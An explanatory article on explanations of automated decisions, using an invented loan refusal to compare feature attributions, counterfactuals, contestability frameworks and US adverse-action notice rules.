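# Explanations of automated decisions: generic reasons, evidence trails and the ability to contest

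## What an explanation of an automated decision is for

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or mostly makes, by applying rules or a statistical model to data about that person. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit, employers to sift job applications, and schools to flag suspected cheating. The person affected often gets a short statement explaining the decision, and laws in several places now require one in some form. Many of these statements are *generic explanations*, which would read the same for thousands of people with quite different facts and are hard to act on.

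Two kinds of people may need to use an explanation of an automated decision. The *decision subject* is the person the decision concerns, such as a loan applicant. The *reviewer* is anyone who has to judge whether the output is right, before or after it takes effect, such as a loan officer who signs refusals or a clerk who handles complaints. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* that most so-called decision tools only produce a recommendation, which someone can follow or ignore, so there is often a reviewer. The reviewer's typical mistake is *overreliance*, or accepting an AI output that is wrong.

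The decision subject knows her own life in detail but usually sees only the decision letter. According to Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, she needs information to understand the decision, to decide whether to contest it, and to use as grounds if she does. One text may not be able to do all of this. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) treats as an open question whether an explanation that helps someone decide to contest is also enough for the review that follows.

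### An invented loan case

In a hypothetical case, Joan Carter applies for a loan. The lender's model estimates the probability that she will repay at 0.58, and the lender refuses her because its minimum is 0.60. Her file lists two missed payments, but one belongs to someone else with the same name and was added by mistake. The only reason on the refusal notice is "insufficient credit history".

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes the same standard set-up for lending, in which the lender compares an estimated probability with a threshold. It lists public records of a different person with the same name among the errors that get into files. Applicants usually don't notice such errors, because they know only the data they entered.

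The facts above are not enough to determine whether removing the namesake's missed payment would close the 0.02 gap between Carter's estimate and the threshold. To find out, someone would have to correct the file and run the model again.

"Insufficient credit history" is a generic explanation, close to what psychologists call a placebic one, which has the form of a reason but contains no information. It also describes Carter's file badly, because it implies that the record has too little in it when it actually has one entry too many. In the United States, the letter would be an *adverse action notice*, which a lender must send when it refuses credit and which must give the specific reasons.

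An *evidence trail* is the record that links a decision to the data, sources, rules, model version and people that produced it. For Carter, it would show who reported each missed payment and under what date of birth, which version of the model returned 0.58, and who set the threshold at 0.60. *Evidence surfacing* means showing the reader that material so that she can inspect it directly. A lender can keep a complete evidence trail but send only a three-word reason in its letter.

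### Two ways to generate something more specific

Researchers have developed various ways to explain a single output of a complicated model, and two kinds matter most for decisions about people.

A *feature attribution* scores how much each input pushed the output up or down. One well-known method, SHAP, splits the output into a baseline plus a contribution from each input. In an example by Tajouri and colleagues, a default risk of 0.8 equals a baseline of 0.4, plus 0.3 for two recent defaults, plus 0.2 for low income, minus 0.1 for a stable job. Another method, LIME, varies the applicant's data slightly many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear formula to the results.

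A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. For example, the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. The same decision can have many such explanations, and which change counts as "smallest" depends on how the designer chooses to compare changes in different inputs, such as income and payment record.

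Both techniques describe how the model behaves on the data it received. An attribution for Carter might accurately show that "missed payments: 2" lowered her score, but the method cannot detect whether the 2 should have been a 1.

### Three purposes that one text often has to serve

People want explanations for different purposes. Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish three in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*.

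One purpose of an explanation is to justify using the system as a whole. The evidence is the system's track record: how well it predicts on data it has not seen, how it performs across demographic groups, and whether the quantity it predicts is a fair proxy for what people care about. Developers and institutions have the burden of proof, and most people affected by the decisions can only rely on experts to have checked the evidence. Carter's lender might do very well on all of these measures, but even if its model is right about 95 applicants in 100, Carter still would not know whether she is among the other five.

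*Recourse* is the ability to get a better decision in future by changing one's circumstances. Huang and Grote give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview. Such advice presupposes that the decision was sound and that the institution and the applicant are cooperating.

*Contestability* is the ability to challenge a past decision as wrong, have it reviewed and, if it was wrong, have it reversed. The decision subject suspects an error, and the institution may have reasons not to help her find it, since it could lose trust or face liability. Huang and Grote distinguish information that is enough to trigger a review from information that is enough to overturn the decision. Carter's statement that one of the missed payments is not hers ought to trigger a review, but it is not enough to overturn the decision until somebody has confirmed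 it and rerun the model. What suffices for reversal has its own formal treatment. Some writers use the word more broadly. Alfrink et al. call AI systems contestable if they are open to human intervention throughout their lifecycle, including during design. The narrow sense is more useful for deciding what a letter to Carter should contain.

These purposes conflict in practice, as Carter's case shows. Suppose the lender had written that an extra $200 a month in income would have raised her estimate to 0.60. This might be excellent recourse advice, but by following it she would be working longer hours to make up for a stranger's missed payment. Tajouri and colleagues compare two similar notices, one that cites a missed card payment and an income below the threshold, and one that tells the applicant how much more she would need to earn. They judge the second more helpful because she can act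 on it. That seems right if her file is accurate, but if it isn't, the first notice, though clumsier, is the one that exposes the mistake.

Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual can be expected to serve both recourse and contestability. They argue from discrimination cases, where the features that help a person contest a decision (race, age, gender) tend to be ones she cannot change, while recourse needs features she can. A similar problem arises with errors in the record. A program that searches only for changes Carter could make would leave out her payment history, even if it contained an error, because nobody can change whether past payments were made on time.

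### The reason that operated and the reason someone writes later

An explanation, in the strict sense that Tajouri and colleagues propose, describes how a decision was made. A *justification*, used here for a single decision rather than a whole system, gives reasons meant to make the decision acceptable. A justification can be honest, and a good one may be exactly what a decision subject wants to hear. It becomes a *rationalisation* when someone composes it afterwards and presents it as the reason for the decision, though it played no part in making it.

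Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that a record written after the decision may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation. Lyons and colleagues note that people who make high-stakes decisions often have to document their reasons as they go, to guard against inaccurate accounts later.

The technical methods fall under the same suspicion. An explanation's *faithfulness* usually means how far it reports what actually produced the output. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, regard both LIME and SHAP as after-the-fact rationalisation. They argue that LIME's linear formula for one refused applicant, Steve, would differ from its formula for another, Stacey, because a straight line that touches a curve at one point cannot follow it everywhere. The geometry is correct, but it doesn't quite establish their conclusion, because each formula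 can still be a fair description of the model near that applicant, and whether it is has to be tested.

Their larger claim is that decision subjects should not care much about any of this. They distinguish motivating reasons, which moved the decision-maker, from normative reasons, which show that the decision was a good one, and hold that a right to normative reasons is what matters to decision subjects. They observe that an appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, rather than trying to work out what really moved the trial judge.

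The analogy suits many disputes, but it fails for Carter. As Babic and colleagues say, an American appeal court typically treats the facts as fixed, and in Carter's case the error is in the facts. They could reply that the refusal fails their test too, because no acceptable moral reason supports refusing a woman credit over someone else's missed payment. That is true, but somebody has to check what went into the decision to find that out.

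### Four questions to put to any stated reason

Four questions follow from all this:

- Is the reason specific to this case?
- Is it what actually drove the decision?
- Can the reader check it?
- Does it give grounds for a challenge?

Brandes similarly distinguishes between whether the reasons stated in a decision record are specific enough to use, whether they are true, and whether the decision was right. None of the four questions covers the last of these. A wrong decision can come with a reason that passes all four, and that reason is how someone discovers the decision was wrong.

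The table sets five things the lender might have written to Carter against the questions. The wordings are as invented as the case.

| What the notice might state | Specific to her? | What drove the decision? | Can she check it? | Grounds for a challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Insufficient credit history" | No | Unclear | No | No |
| "Your estimate was 0.58; we require 0.60" | Yes | Yes, but only the last step | No, she cannot recompute it | Very weak |
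| "With $200 more income a month we would have approved the loan" | Yes | True of the model, silent about the missed payments | Only if she can query the model | No |
| "Borrowers with a missed payment default more often than average" | No | Perhaps not | Yes, against published statistics | No |
| "Your file shows these two missed payments", with lender and date | Yes | Only if they lowered the estimate | Yes | Yes, one is not hers |

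The score alone is of very little use to Carter, but it does show that she was close to the line. Another model, equally accurate overall, might have put her above it. Researchers call it *predictive multiplicity* when equally accurate models give different answers about the same person.

The itemised list of missed payments is the best of these explanations, but even it can fail to show what drove the decision. Suppose the model gave most weight to income and hardly any to payment history. Carter would spot the namesake's entry and win a review, but the corrected file would score 0.58 again.

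The sentence about borrowers in general matters because that kind of sentence can be mistaken for evidence. Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, built a program solely to defend decisions after they were made. They used records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial tool named COMPAS had scored for risk of reoffending. For each defendant, the program searched for true statements that people who shared one or two features with the defendant (such as the charge or the number of juvenile convictions) reoffended significantly more, or less, often than arrested people in general. Anyone could confirm such a statement from past records. In 846 of the 1,235 cases they tested, or 68%, the program found one statement that supported a "high risk" decision and another that supported "low risk". When the researchers simulated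 a decision system that sorted defendants by race, the program could still defend 88% of that system's decisions without mentioning race.

The program could try many statements and keep whichever suited, with no statistical correction for the number of attempts. A lender with a short fixed list of permitted reasons would have less room to do this. The researchers also found contradictions when they compared many cases, although they found no threshold that separated bad faith from simplification. The result is still serious for a person who sees only her own letter. Confirming that the explanation is true is easier for her than using it to tell whether the decision is correct. An explanation's *verifiability* is how far it lets her tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, and a true statement that is available whichever way the decision goes does not help her do that.

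Whether an error is found also depends on who checks the file. A loan officer can open Carter's file, but two missed payments under the right name will look ordinary to him unless he compares dates of birth. Carter would recognise the stray entry at once, but she has not seen the file. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, in a similar position. The bank has refused her because her debt-to-income ratio is too high, and the ratio may rest on a clerical error or old data. A counterfactual would reveal the error only if it mentioned that ratio. They suggest a much simpler remedy, in which the bank asks her to confirm that its record is correct and, if it is not, corrects it and runs the application again.

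## What information gives grounds for overturning a decision

Showing applicants their own records is an easy way to catch errors like the one in Joan Carter's file. Much of the research on explaining automated decisions has instead focused on how the model behaves, partly in the hope that a refused applicant could use the explanation to show that the refusal was wrong. In an influential paper, *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued that counterfactuals could help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change to get a better one, without the lender having to reveal how its model works.

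### The case for counterfactuals

To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an altered applicant, x′, who makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, y′ is the desired output, x is the real applicant, x′ is the altered applicant, and d is the distance between x and x′. The squared term shrinks as f(x′) approaches y′, and the distance term shrinks as x′ comes to resemble x. The program raises the weight λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

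Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring the distance by dividing the change in each variable by that variable's typical spread among applicants and adding up the results. They measure spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. Explanations found this way tend to change only a few variables, which makes them easier to read.

This choice can determine what Carter learns. If most applicants have no missed payments, the median absolute deviation for missed payments is zero, and the formula would divide by zero. The designer has to substitute another number. If that number is large, the formula treats a change in missed payments as small, so the notice may well mention them. If it is small, the notice will probably mention income.

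Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who learns that she was refused because of her low income, and who contests the refusal because the lender's data about her finances are wrong or incomplete. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of items about one person, and a counterfactual would at least give her a place to start looking. The counterfactual is more useful if the lender corrects the data and reruns the model. If a person instead decides afresh and ignores the algorithm, the reasons for the original decision make little practical difference.

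A counterfactual can also direct the applicant away from the error. If Carter's notice states that the lender would have approved the loan had her yearly income been $3,000 higher, she will check her income, find it correct and have no reason to ask for the input record, which contains the namesake's entry.

### Combining explanations with intuition

In Freiesleben and colleagues' reconstruction, Selbst and Barocas (2018) suggested another way explanations can reveal mistakes. People have rules of thumb about how decisions should be made, and an explanation that conflicts with one of them may point to an error. One rule is continuity, which means that people with very similar records should get the same decision. Another is monotonicity, which means, for example, that a higher income should not lower an applicant's chances if all else is equal. People also believe that certain facts are sufficient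 reasons to approve or refuse an application.

Freiesleben and colleagues produced a clash of this kind with 1,000 German credit records. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree refused one applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved them for 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more money improved this applicant's chances.

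The model was deliberately overfitted and classified only 68% of the applicants in the test set correctly. Approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate, since 70% of the people in the data were good risks. The example shows that such clashes can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often they happen in models that careful lenders use.

Intuitions can also be wrong. A lender may have good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and exceptionally high incomes sometimes come from irregular work. Wachter and colleagues cite a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which algorithms became less accurate and slightly more racist when they relied mainly on features that people believed to be fair.

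Freiesleben and colleagues go further and argue that even a clash with a correct intuition is usually not enough to overturn a decision. Their argument depends on what it means for a decision to be wrong.

### Three standards for the same decision

Let 1 stand for approval and 0 for refusal, and let y be 1 if the applicant would in fact repay and 0 if she would not. Freiesleben and colleagues define three decisions:

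- The *normatively correct* decision matches what is true of the person: d* = y.
- The *epistemically correct* decision matches what her true record x warrants: d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here p(x) is the true probability that someone with that record repays, and τ is the lender's threshold.
- The *actual* decision uses what the lender has: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the record on file.

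The lender's record of Carter, x̃, contains two missed payments, while the accurate record, x, contains one. The model uses x̃ to estimate her probability of repaying, p̂(x̃), at 0.58. This is below the threshold τ of 0.60, so the lender refuses her the loan. Nobody knows her true probability of repaying, p(x), or whether she would repay.

"Normatively correct" here means only that a decision fits the lender's own aim of lending to people who will repay. A lender that uses a threshold accepts some mistakes. If 55 in every 100 people with a certain record would repay, a lender with a threshold of 0.60 will refuse all 100. Each refusal will be epistemically correct, but 55 will be normatively incorrect.

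Freiesleben and colleagues hold lenders to their own standards because most disputes are settled by negotiation rather than in court, and a lender finds it hard to reject a principle it already claims to follow. But this gives little help to someone who objects to the principle itself, for instance because the threshold is too strict or the data reflect past discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge such ethical grounds for contesting a decision but set them aside.

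From these definitions they derive four levels of contestability:

| Level | What is wrong | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision doesn't match what is true of the person | Relevant evidence that the model never considered |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision doesn't match what her true record warrants | Wrong facts on file, or disagreement among equally good models |
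| Somewhere contestability | The model gets the decision wrong for some similar record | A counterfactual or anchor that clashes with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability estimate is off for some similar record | A LIME explanation that clashes with a correct intuition |

Only normative and epistemic contestability concern the decision the person received. Most models make some errors, so an error about a similar record is a very weak reason to reverse that decision.

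If the file is accurate, an epistemically incorrect decision implies that the model made an error on that record. This does not follow if the file is inaccurate. Carter's lender could have a model that is right about every possible record and still wrongly refuse her because it ran the model on the wrong record. Even a perfect method for finding errors in the model would not detect this mistake.

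### Why an error nearby is not enough

If two similar applicants should get the same decision, a model that approves one and refuses the other has got one of the decisions wrong, but a counterfactual doesn't show which one.

Freiesleben and colleagues give an artificial example with a single feature x between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment equals x and the threshold is 0.5, so the lender should refuse everyone below 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x when x is 0.5 or above.

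An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40, and the lender refuses her. A counterfactual shows that at 0.26 she would have got 0.52 and been approved. (The paper uses 0.25, but this gives exactly 0.5, which its own rule would refuse.) It seems odd that such a small difference changes the outcome, and both applicants should indeed get the same decision, which is refusal. The model's mistake is approving people at 0.26, so the applicant who found it has no claim to a loan.

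LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. In the same example, the model's estimate falls as x rises from 0.5 to 0.7, although the true probability rises. At 0.55, the estimate is 0.90 when it should be 0.55. A LIME explanation for an applicant at 0.6 would correctly report the downward slope, but the model rightly approves everyone in this range, so there is no wrong decision nearby.

LIME's slope must also fit the model well enough to be evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues compare the average squared gap between LIME's line and the model with the variance that the suspicious feature contributes to the line. If the gap is smaller than this variance, and the program varied the features independently, then some nearby estimate must be wrong, because a model that never falls as the feature rises cannot follow a falling line closely. The closest such a model can get is to stay flat as the feature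 rises, and the average squared gap is then already equal to that variance.

The argument about anchors is less convincing. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision about people like the applicant. It might conflict with a rule that certain facts are sufficient for the opposite decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the anchor's conditions and the rule's conditions overlap enough, some nearby decision is wrong. In their example, the decision about the applicant is correct. The rule covers only people below 0.5, and she is at 0.55, so it doesn't apply to her. If a correct rule did cover an applicant and the lender had decided the other way, the decision would be wrong by the lender's own standard. The anchor would add very little, and the applicant would still have to show that the rule has no exceptions.

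### Wrong facts on file

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can give better grounds for overturning a decision. The most straightforward is evidence that the facts on file are wrong. An applicant has grounds for reversal if she can prove that her true record is x rather than the x̃ on file, and if the model makes a different decision on x.

If Carter's corrected file scores 0.63, the lender's own rule requires approval. If it scores 0.59, the lender should still correct the file, but the refusal stands.

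This argument makes the strong assumption that the model is right about corrected records. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a lender could deny this only by questioning the model it relies on. That is a good answer in a dispute with a lender, but it doesn't show that 0.63 is an accurate estimate of Carter's chances of repaying.

Carter also needs a way to get the new score. Freiesleben and colleagues propose *what-if access*, which would let her run the model on a limited set of relevant inputs that she chooses. They pair this with a duty to inform people of the data used about them. Carter needs both, because she would only think to try "missed payments: 1" if she knew that the file listed 2.

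### Equally good models that disagree

Suppose instead that Carter's file is correct and she did miss two payments. The lender could still have built a different model. Some choices in building a model, such as which type to use, reflect knowledge of lending. Others follow convention or are arbitrary, such as the random seed, a number that fixes the random steps in training.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose drawing many models at random from the same selection process, all of which perform well enough for the lender to have used them. They call this a Rashomon set. Suppose that the lender trains 100 such models and 35 of them approve Carter. The theorem gives a lower bound on the chance of error:

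chance of an epistemically incorrect decision ≥ min(share approving, share refusing) = min(0.35, 0.65) = 0.35

If Carter's record warrants approval, the 65 models that refuse her are wrong, and if it warrants refusal, the 35 that approve her are wrong. So at least 35 of the 100 models are wrong about her.

The 35% bound applies to a model drawn at random, before anyone knows what it decides, so it isn't the probability that Carter's refusal was wrong. Her lender has already chosen its model, and that model refused her. If her record warrants refusal, the 35 mistaken models are all ones the lender didn't use. To calculate the probability that this refusal is wrong, one would also need to know how likely it was that her record warranted approval, which the theorem doesn't provide.

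The bound also does not depend on which side has the majority. If 65 of the 100 models would approve another refused applicant, her figure is also 0.35, even though her complaint seems considerably stronger than Carter's.

The sample has to be large and honestly drawn. If exactly half of all eligible models would approve someone, a sample of two gives an average estimate of 0.25 rather than 0.5. Freiesleben and colleagues also want the lender to draw the models without using the applicant's features, so that it can't select models that agree about her.

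They list predictive multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can warrant reversal. This seems too strong for a case like Carter's, since a majority vote of the 100 models would still refuse her. But the disagreement among the models does show that the refusal may have depended on something as irrelevant as a random seed, and that her record alone doesn't settle the matter. That is a good reason for a person to review the case and consider other evidence.

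### Evidence the model never considered

A model uses a fixed list of features, whereas a human decision-maker can consider whatever someone brings. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who shows her professor early drafts, handwritten notes or the document's version history. They call such material *overruling evidence* if adding it to the features would change the epistemically correct decision. For instance, Carter might have years of receipts for rent, which the lender's model has no data on.

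They support this with a theorem that, for ideal predictions, additional evidence can never increase the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. As stated, the theorem holds for a threshold of 0.5 but can fail for others, including the 0.60 minimum that Carter's lender uses. Suppose that 100 applicants have identical records and 61 of them would repay. The lender approves them all and makes 39 mistakes. New evidence then divides them into two groups of 50, in which 27 and 34 people would repay. The lender now refuses the first group, including the 27 who would repay, and approves the second, in which 16 people default, so it makes 43 mistakes.

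The lender has still gained by its own standards. A threshold of 0.60 implies that a bad loan is one and a half times as costly as a wrongful refusal, and on this weighting the total cost falls from 58.5 to 51. So more evidence still makes for better decisions in general, but it doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes.

The lender has no model that includes rent receipts, so Carter would have to argue that they raise her chances enough, and the outcome would probably depend on negotiation. For some wrong decisions, no evidence would help the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues mention an applicant who looks certain to default but later wins the lottery and repays.

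### What counterfactuals miss when the lender is an opponent

Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that the lender and the applicant both want a correct decision. Huang and Grote assume that the two parties' interests conflict, and examine whether counterfactuals would help with different kinds of failure. They ask only for enough information to trigger a review, so their pessimistic conclusions don't come from requiring enough to reverse the decision.

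Counterfactuals help most in cases of discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They asked what would have to change for a student's predicted score to be average. When they restricted race to the two values it had in the data, the counterfactuals for black students always included changing their race to white. This is direct evidence that race affected the prediction. But they point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

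Even a relevant counterfactual may be only part of a case. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder who scored badly on personality tests. His complaint depended on it being true that a better score would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness had caused the low score and had little bearing on the job. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support this, but another applicant with the same score and counterfactual might have had no such evidence.

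Another problem is the number of combinations of features someone may have to test. A model might reject a black woman who would also have been rejected as a white woman or a black man, but accepted as a white man. Changing only her race or only her sex would not reveal this. Two suspect features give three combinations to test, counting each feature alone, and ten give 1,023.

An organisation that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can pick harmless ones, a practice that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2025) call explanation hacking. They propose requiring the explanation that best helps the person understand why the decision was made. Huang and Grote think this is insufficient, because an applicant rejected mainly for lack of experience still has grounds to complain if he would have been accepted had he been white.

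Counterfactuals can also help someone see that a generally accurate model has misjudged an unusual person, but only if they have the relevant background knowledge. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he weren't vegan. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and patients with this condition tend to have too much iron. To contest the prediction, he has to understand how his diet, iron levels, fatigue and diagnosis are related. If the model had no data on the diagnosis, it is also overruling evidence in the sense of Freiesleben and colleagues.

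Huang and Grote also regard counterfactuals as an inefficient way to find simple input errors, such as the possible one in Aisha's mortgage application.

### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote propose letting decision subjects choose the counterfactuals. In what they call a multi-shot approach, a person could query the model a limited number of times to test her own suspicions. Behm could have asked what would have happened with a better personality score, and then with a different race, rather than being told that a PhD would have got him the job.

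They recognise that people often won't know what to ask, and compare this to a patient with an unexplained headache who can't tell which of her habits matter, whereas a good doctor knows what to ask her. They therefore suggest case workers with legal, statistical and domain expertise, and fuller public documentation of which features a model relies on most.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sets out a more detailed version called *counterfactual interrogation*. Someone who receives an adverse decision would have 30 days to request access to a test system, which must run the same version of the model that made the decision. They could submit up to 50 altered applications and would see scores, confidence intervals and percentiles, but nothing about the model's internal workings.

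In Stewart's example, a hiring system rejects Maria, who is 58, with a score of 0.42 against a threshold of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, while changing her name raises it to 0.58. Stewart proposes several tests for when such differences justify an appeal: a change that moves the score across the threshold, a shift of more than 15 percentile points, a shift of more than 5 points for someone near the threshold, or at least three changes that fit a known pattern of discrimination. The change to Maria's graduation year meets the first test.

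| | Freiesleben and colleagues | Huang and Grote | Stewart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical query | The corrected record | A suspected bad reason, such as race or a test score | An equivalent application with a different name, date or wording |
| Limit | A limited set of relevant inputs | A limited number of queries | 50 queries |
| Help for the person | Disclosure of the data used | Case workers and fuller documentation | Ready-made tests and public testing services |
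| Effect of a different result | Reversal, if she proves the correction | Review | Appeal, in which the organisation must justify the difference |

These proposals all let a person run a model on altered inputs, but the results support different conclusions. When Carter enters her corrected record, the result is direct evidence of what the lender should have decided. When changing only her race reverses the decision, the complaint is that race made any difference, whether or not the model's estimate was accurate.

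By contrast, rewording an application can reveal an error without showing which result is wrong. Stewart mentions a system that responds differently to "anxiety" and "anxiety symptoms". This clashes with continuity, so at least one of the two results is wrong, as in the artificial lending example. Under Stewart's rule, a divergence leads to an appeal rather than automatic reversal, which is sensible here. Stewart also accepts that people will disagree about which applications are equivalent. They might disagree about Maria's graduation year, for example, since an employer could argue that it changes how much experience she appears to have.

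### Gaming, privacy and trade secrets

Huang and Grote warn that people could use queries to reconstruct a model or infer sensitive information. Techniques for protecting privacy only work if the number of queries is limited. Each restriction makes it less likely that a person with a legitimate complaint will find the evidence for it, so Huang and Grote suggest weighing privacy against what is at stake in the decision.

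People might also learn how to manipulate their applications. Huang and Grote note that manipulation is easier for those who are already privileged, so wider access could increase inequality. Stewart considers the risk manageable. He argues that 50 queries are too few to map a model's decision boundary, and points out that fair housing testing in the United States has operated since 1968 despite similar worries. For fraud detection and national security, he would give access only through licensed representatives.

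The limit of 50 is probably less protective than this suggests. An applicant who wants to know what income would get her approved can halve the range with each query, so ten queries narrow a range of $100,000 to about $100. Applicants could also pool their results. Stewart wants them to share patterns so that they can detect systematic discrimination, but a thousand applicants with 50 queries each could make 50,000 queries. Lenders can reduce the damage by verifying applicants' claims, since knowing the required income is of little use to someone who has to prove hers.

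Organisations can also cheat, for example by making a system behave well on the standard tests but discriminate on real applications. Stewart proposes unannounced audits with unusual tests, compulsory logs of any difference between test mode and normal operation, and penalties modelled on those for emissions fraud.

Wachter and colleagues favour counterfactuals partly because a single one reveals very little about trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that full data disclosure and query access might expose proprietary information, and that training many equally good models would be costly. But they argue that EU data protection law already gives people some claim to this evidence, and that a decision-maker who can't help people contest decisions should perhaps not automate them.

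### Arguing from written norms

Henin and Le Métayer (2021), as summarised by Freiesleben and colleagues, propose a framework in which people contest a decision by appealing to norms and justifications rather than to the model's behaviour. Their interactive tool, Algocate, generates evidence for and against a decision. The framework is attractive for disputes about what ought to count, because the standard comes from outside the model.

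According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the framework is hard to use in practice because it needs a complete logical specification of the norms and a ranking of how strong different arguments are. Carter's lender would have to write down how much a missed payment should count, and whether several years of reliable rent payments outweigh it. Many lenders use a statistical model because they don't have rules this exact. A partial list of norms, such as "a payment missed by someone else never counts", would be much easier to write and would settle Carter's dispute.

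### Whether this asks too much of algorithms

Some critics think a right to explanation holds algorithms to a double standard. Huang and Grote attribute versions of this objection to Zerilli and colleagues (2019), Taylor (2024), and Karlan and Kugelberg (2025). The critics argue that such a right demands far more transparency than people expect from service industries, public policy or even good science. No applicant can ask a human loan officer to reconsider her case 50 times with different details. They conclude that the right should be drastically revised or rejected. Some propose assessing algorithms' effects on society instead, and Grote and Paulo (2025) propose that independent institutions check the safety of algorithms, as they do with medicines.

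Huang and Grote reply that these alternatives leave out the individual's agency. An independent body might establish that a lender's model is safe and accurate, but that wouldn't give Carter any way to get her own refusal corrected. They don't claim this settles the matter, and they leave open how much cost is tolerable.

Stewart gives a more direct defence of treating algorithms differently. Lawyers can cross-examine a human decision-maker but not a model, so testing is the nearest substitute. A model also applies the same procedure to thousands of people, and its numerical scores allow exact comparisons, which are rarely possible with human judgements. The cross-examination point is less persuasive for ordinary loan refusals, because few applicants get to cross-examine a loan officer.

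The objection is much stronger against some of these proposals than others. Americans have had a right to dispute errors in their credit files since 1970, which covers the mistake in Carter's file whether a person or a program refused her. Human decision-makers also already consider extra evidence. But human institutions have no close equivalent to training 100 models to see whether they agree, or to answering 50 hypothetical applications. The case for these methods depends on the stakes of the decision and on how often they would reveal errors that checking the file would miss.

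## What laws require an explanation to contain, and who wins in court

In the United States, a lender that refuses Joan Carter owes her a reason under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes and amends the detailed rules, called Regulation B. The lender can state its reasons in the refusal notice. According to *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, by the trade group America's Credit Unions, it can instead tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them, and then answer within 30 days if she asks. An applicant who doesn't ask may never see a reason.

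Regulation B requires a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for its decision. The lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. "Your estimate was 0.58; we require 0.60" would therefore not be enough, although it is true and specific to Carter. The reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, so it can't give a plausible reason thought of afterwards.

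### Ticking the closest box

The CFPB publishes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", and a space for "other". If the real reason isn't on the list, the lender has to change the form or write the reason in that space. The CFPB emphasised in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) that ticking the closest box is not enough.

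Under an example in Regulation B, a lender that considers only references from banks and similar institutions should write "insufficient bank references" rather than the form's "insufficient credit references". An applicant with excellent references from a finance company would then know that the lender didn't count them, whereas the form's phrase would only puzzle her.

The form also has a box for delinquent debts to other lenders. If the missed payments lowered Carter's score, her lender should have ticked that box, and giving "insufficient credit history" as the reason broke the rule.

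Carter would still have learned very little from the correct box. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant, according to the copy of the regulation republished by the website CustomsMobile and checked for updates in August 2026. It may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". Carter's lender could likewise cite delinquent debts without listing them or naming who reported them, and thousands of other applicants could lawfully receive the same phrase. The lender must give the actual reason for its decision, but not the details Carter would need to check it.

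Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), entitles Carter to more information. A lender that refuses her because of a credit report must disclose the credit score it used and the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. It must also name the credit bureau that supplied the report and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute errors in it. Employers, landlords and insurers who rely on such reports have similar duties. The free copy would help her more than the stated reason, because it would show the namesake's missed payment. But she would have to think to check it, and she couldn't tell from a notice about insufficient history that a stranger's debt is in her file.

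### What the CFPB told lenders that use AI

The 2023 circular applied these rules to lenders that use AI or other complex models. Such models may use data from outside the credit file, including data that seem to have little to do with repaying a loan. In the CFPB's view, lenders must disclose reasons based on such data even if they surprise the applicant. The CFPB had already said in a 2022 circular that a model's complexity does not excuse lenders from giving reasons.

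The 2023 circular gave two main examples. If a model refuses an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believes her profession matters because it affects income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods she bought.

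Lenders could fairly object that, in the second example, the CFPB was using a circular to demand more detail than its own form requires. Under Regulation B, proper use of the official sample forms satisfies the duty to give reasons, and most entries on the checklist are only a few words long. "Purchasing history" is about as detailed as "length of residence", which the regulation expressly allows.

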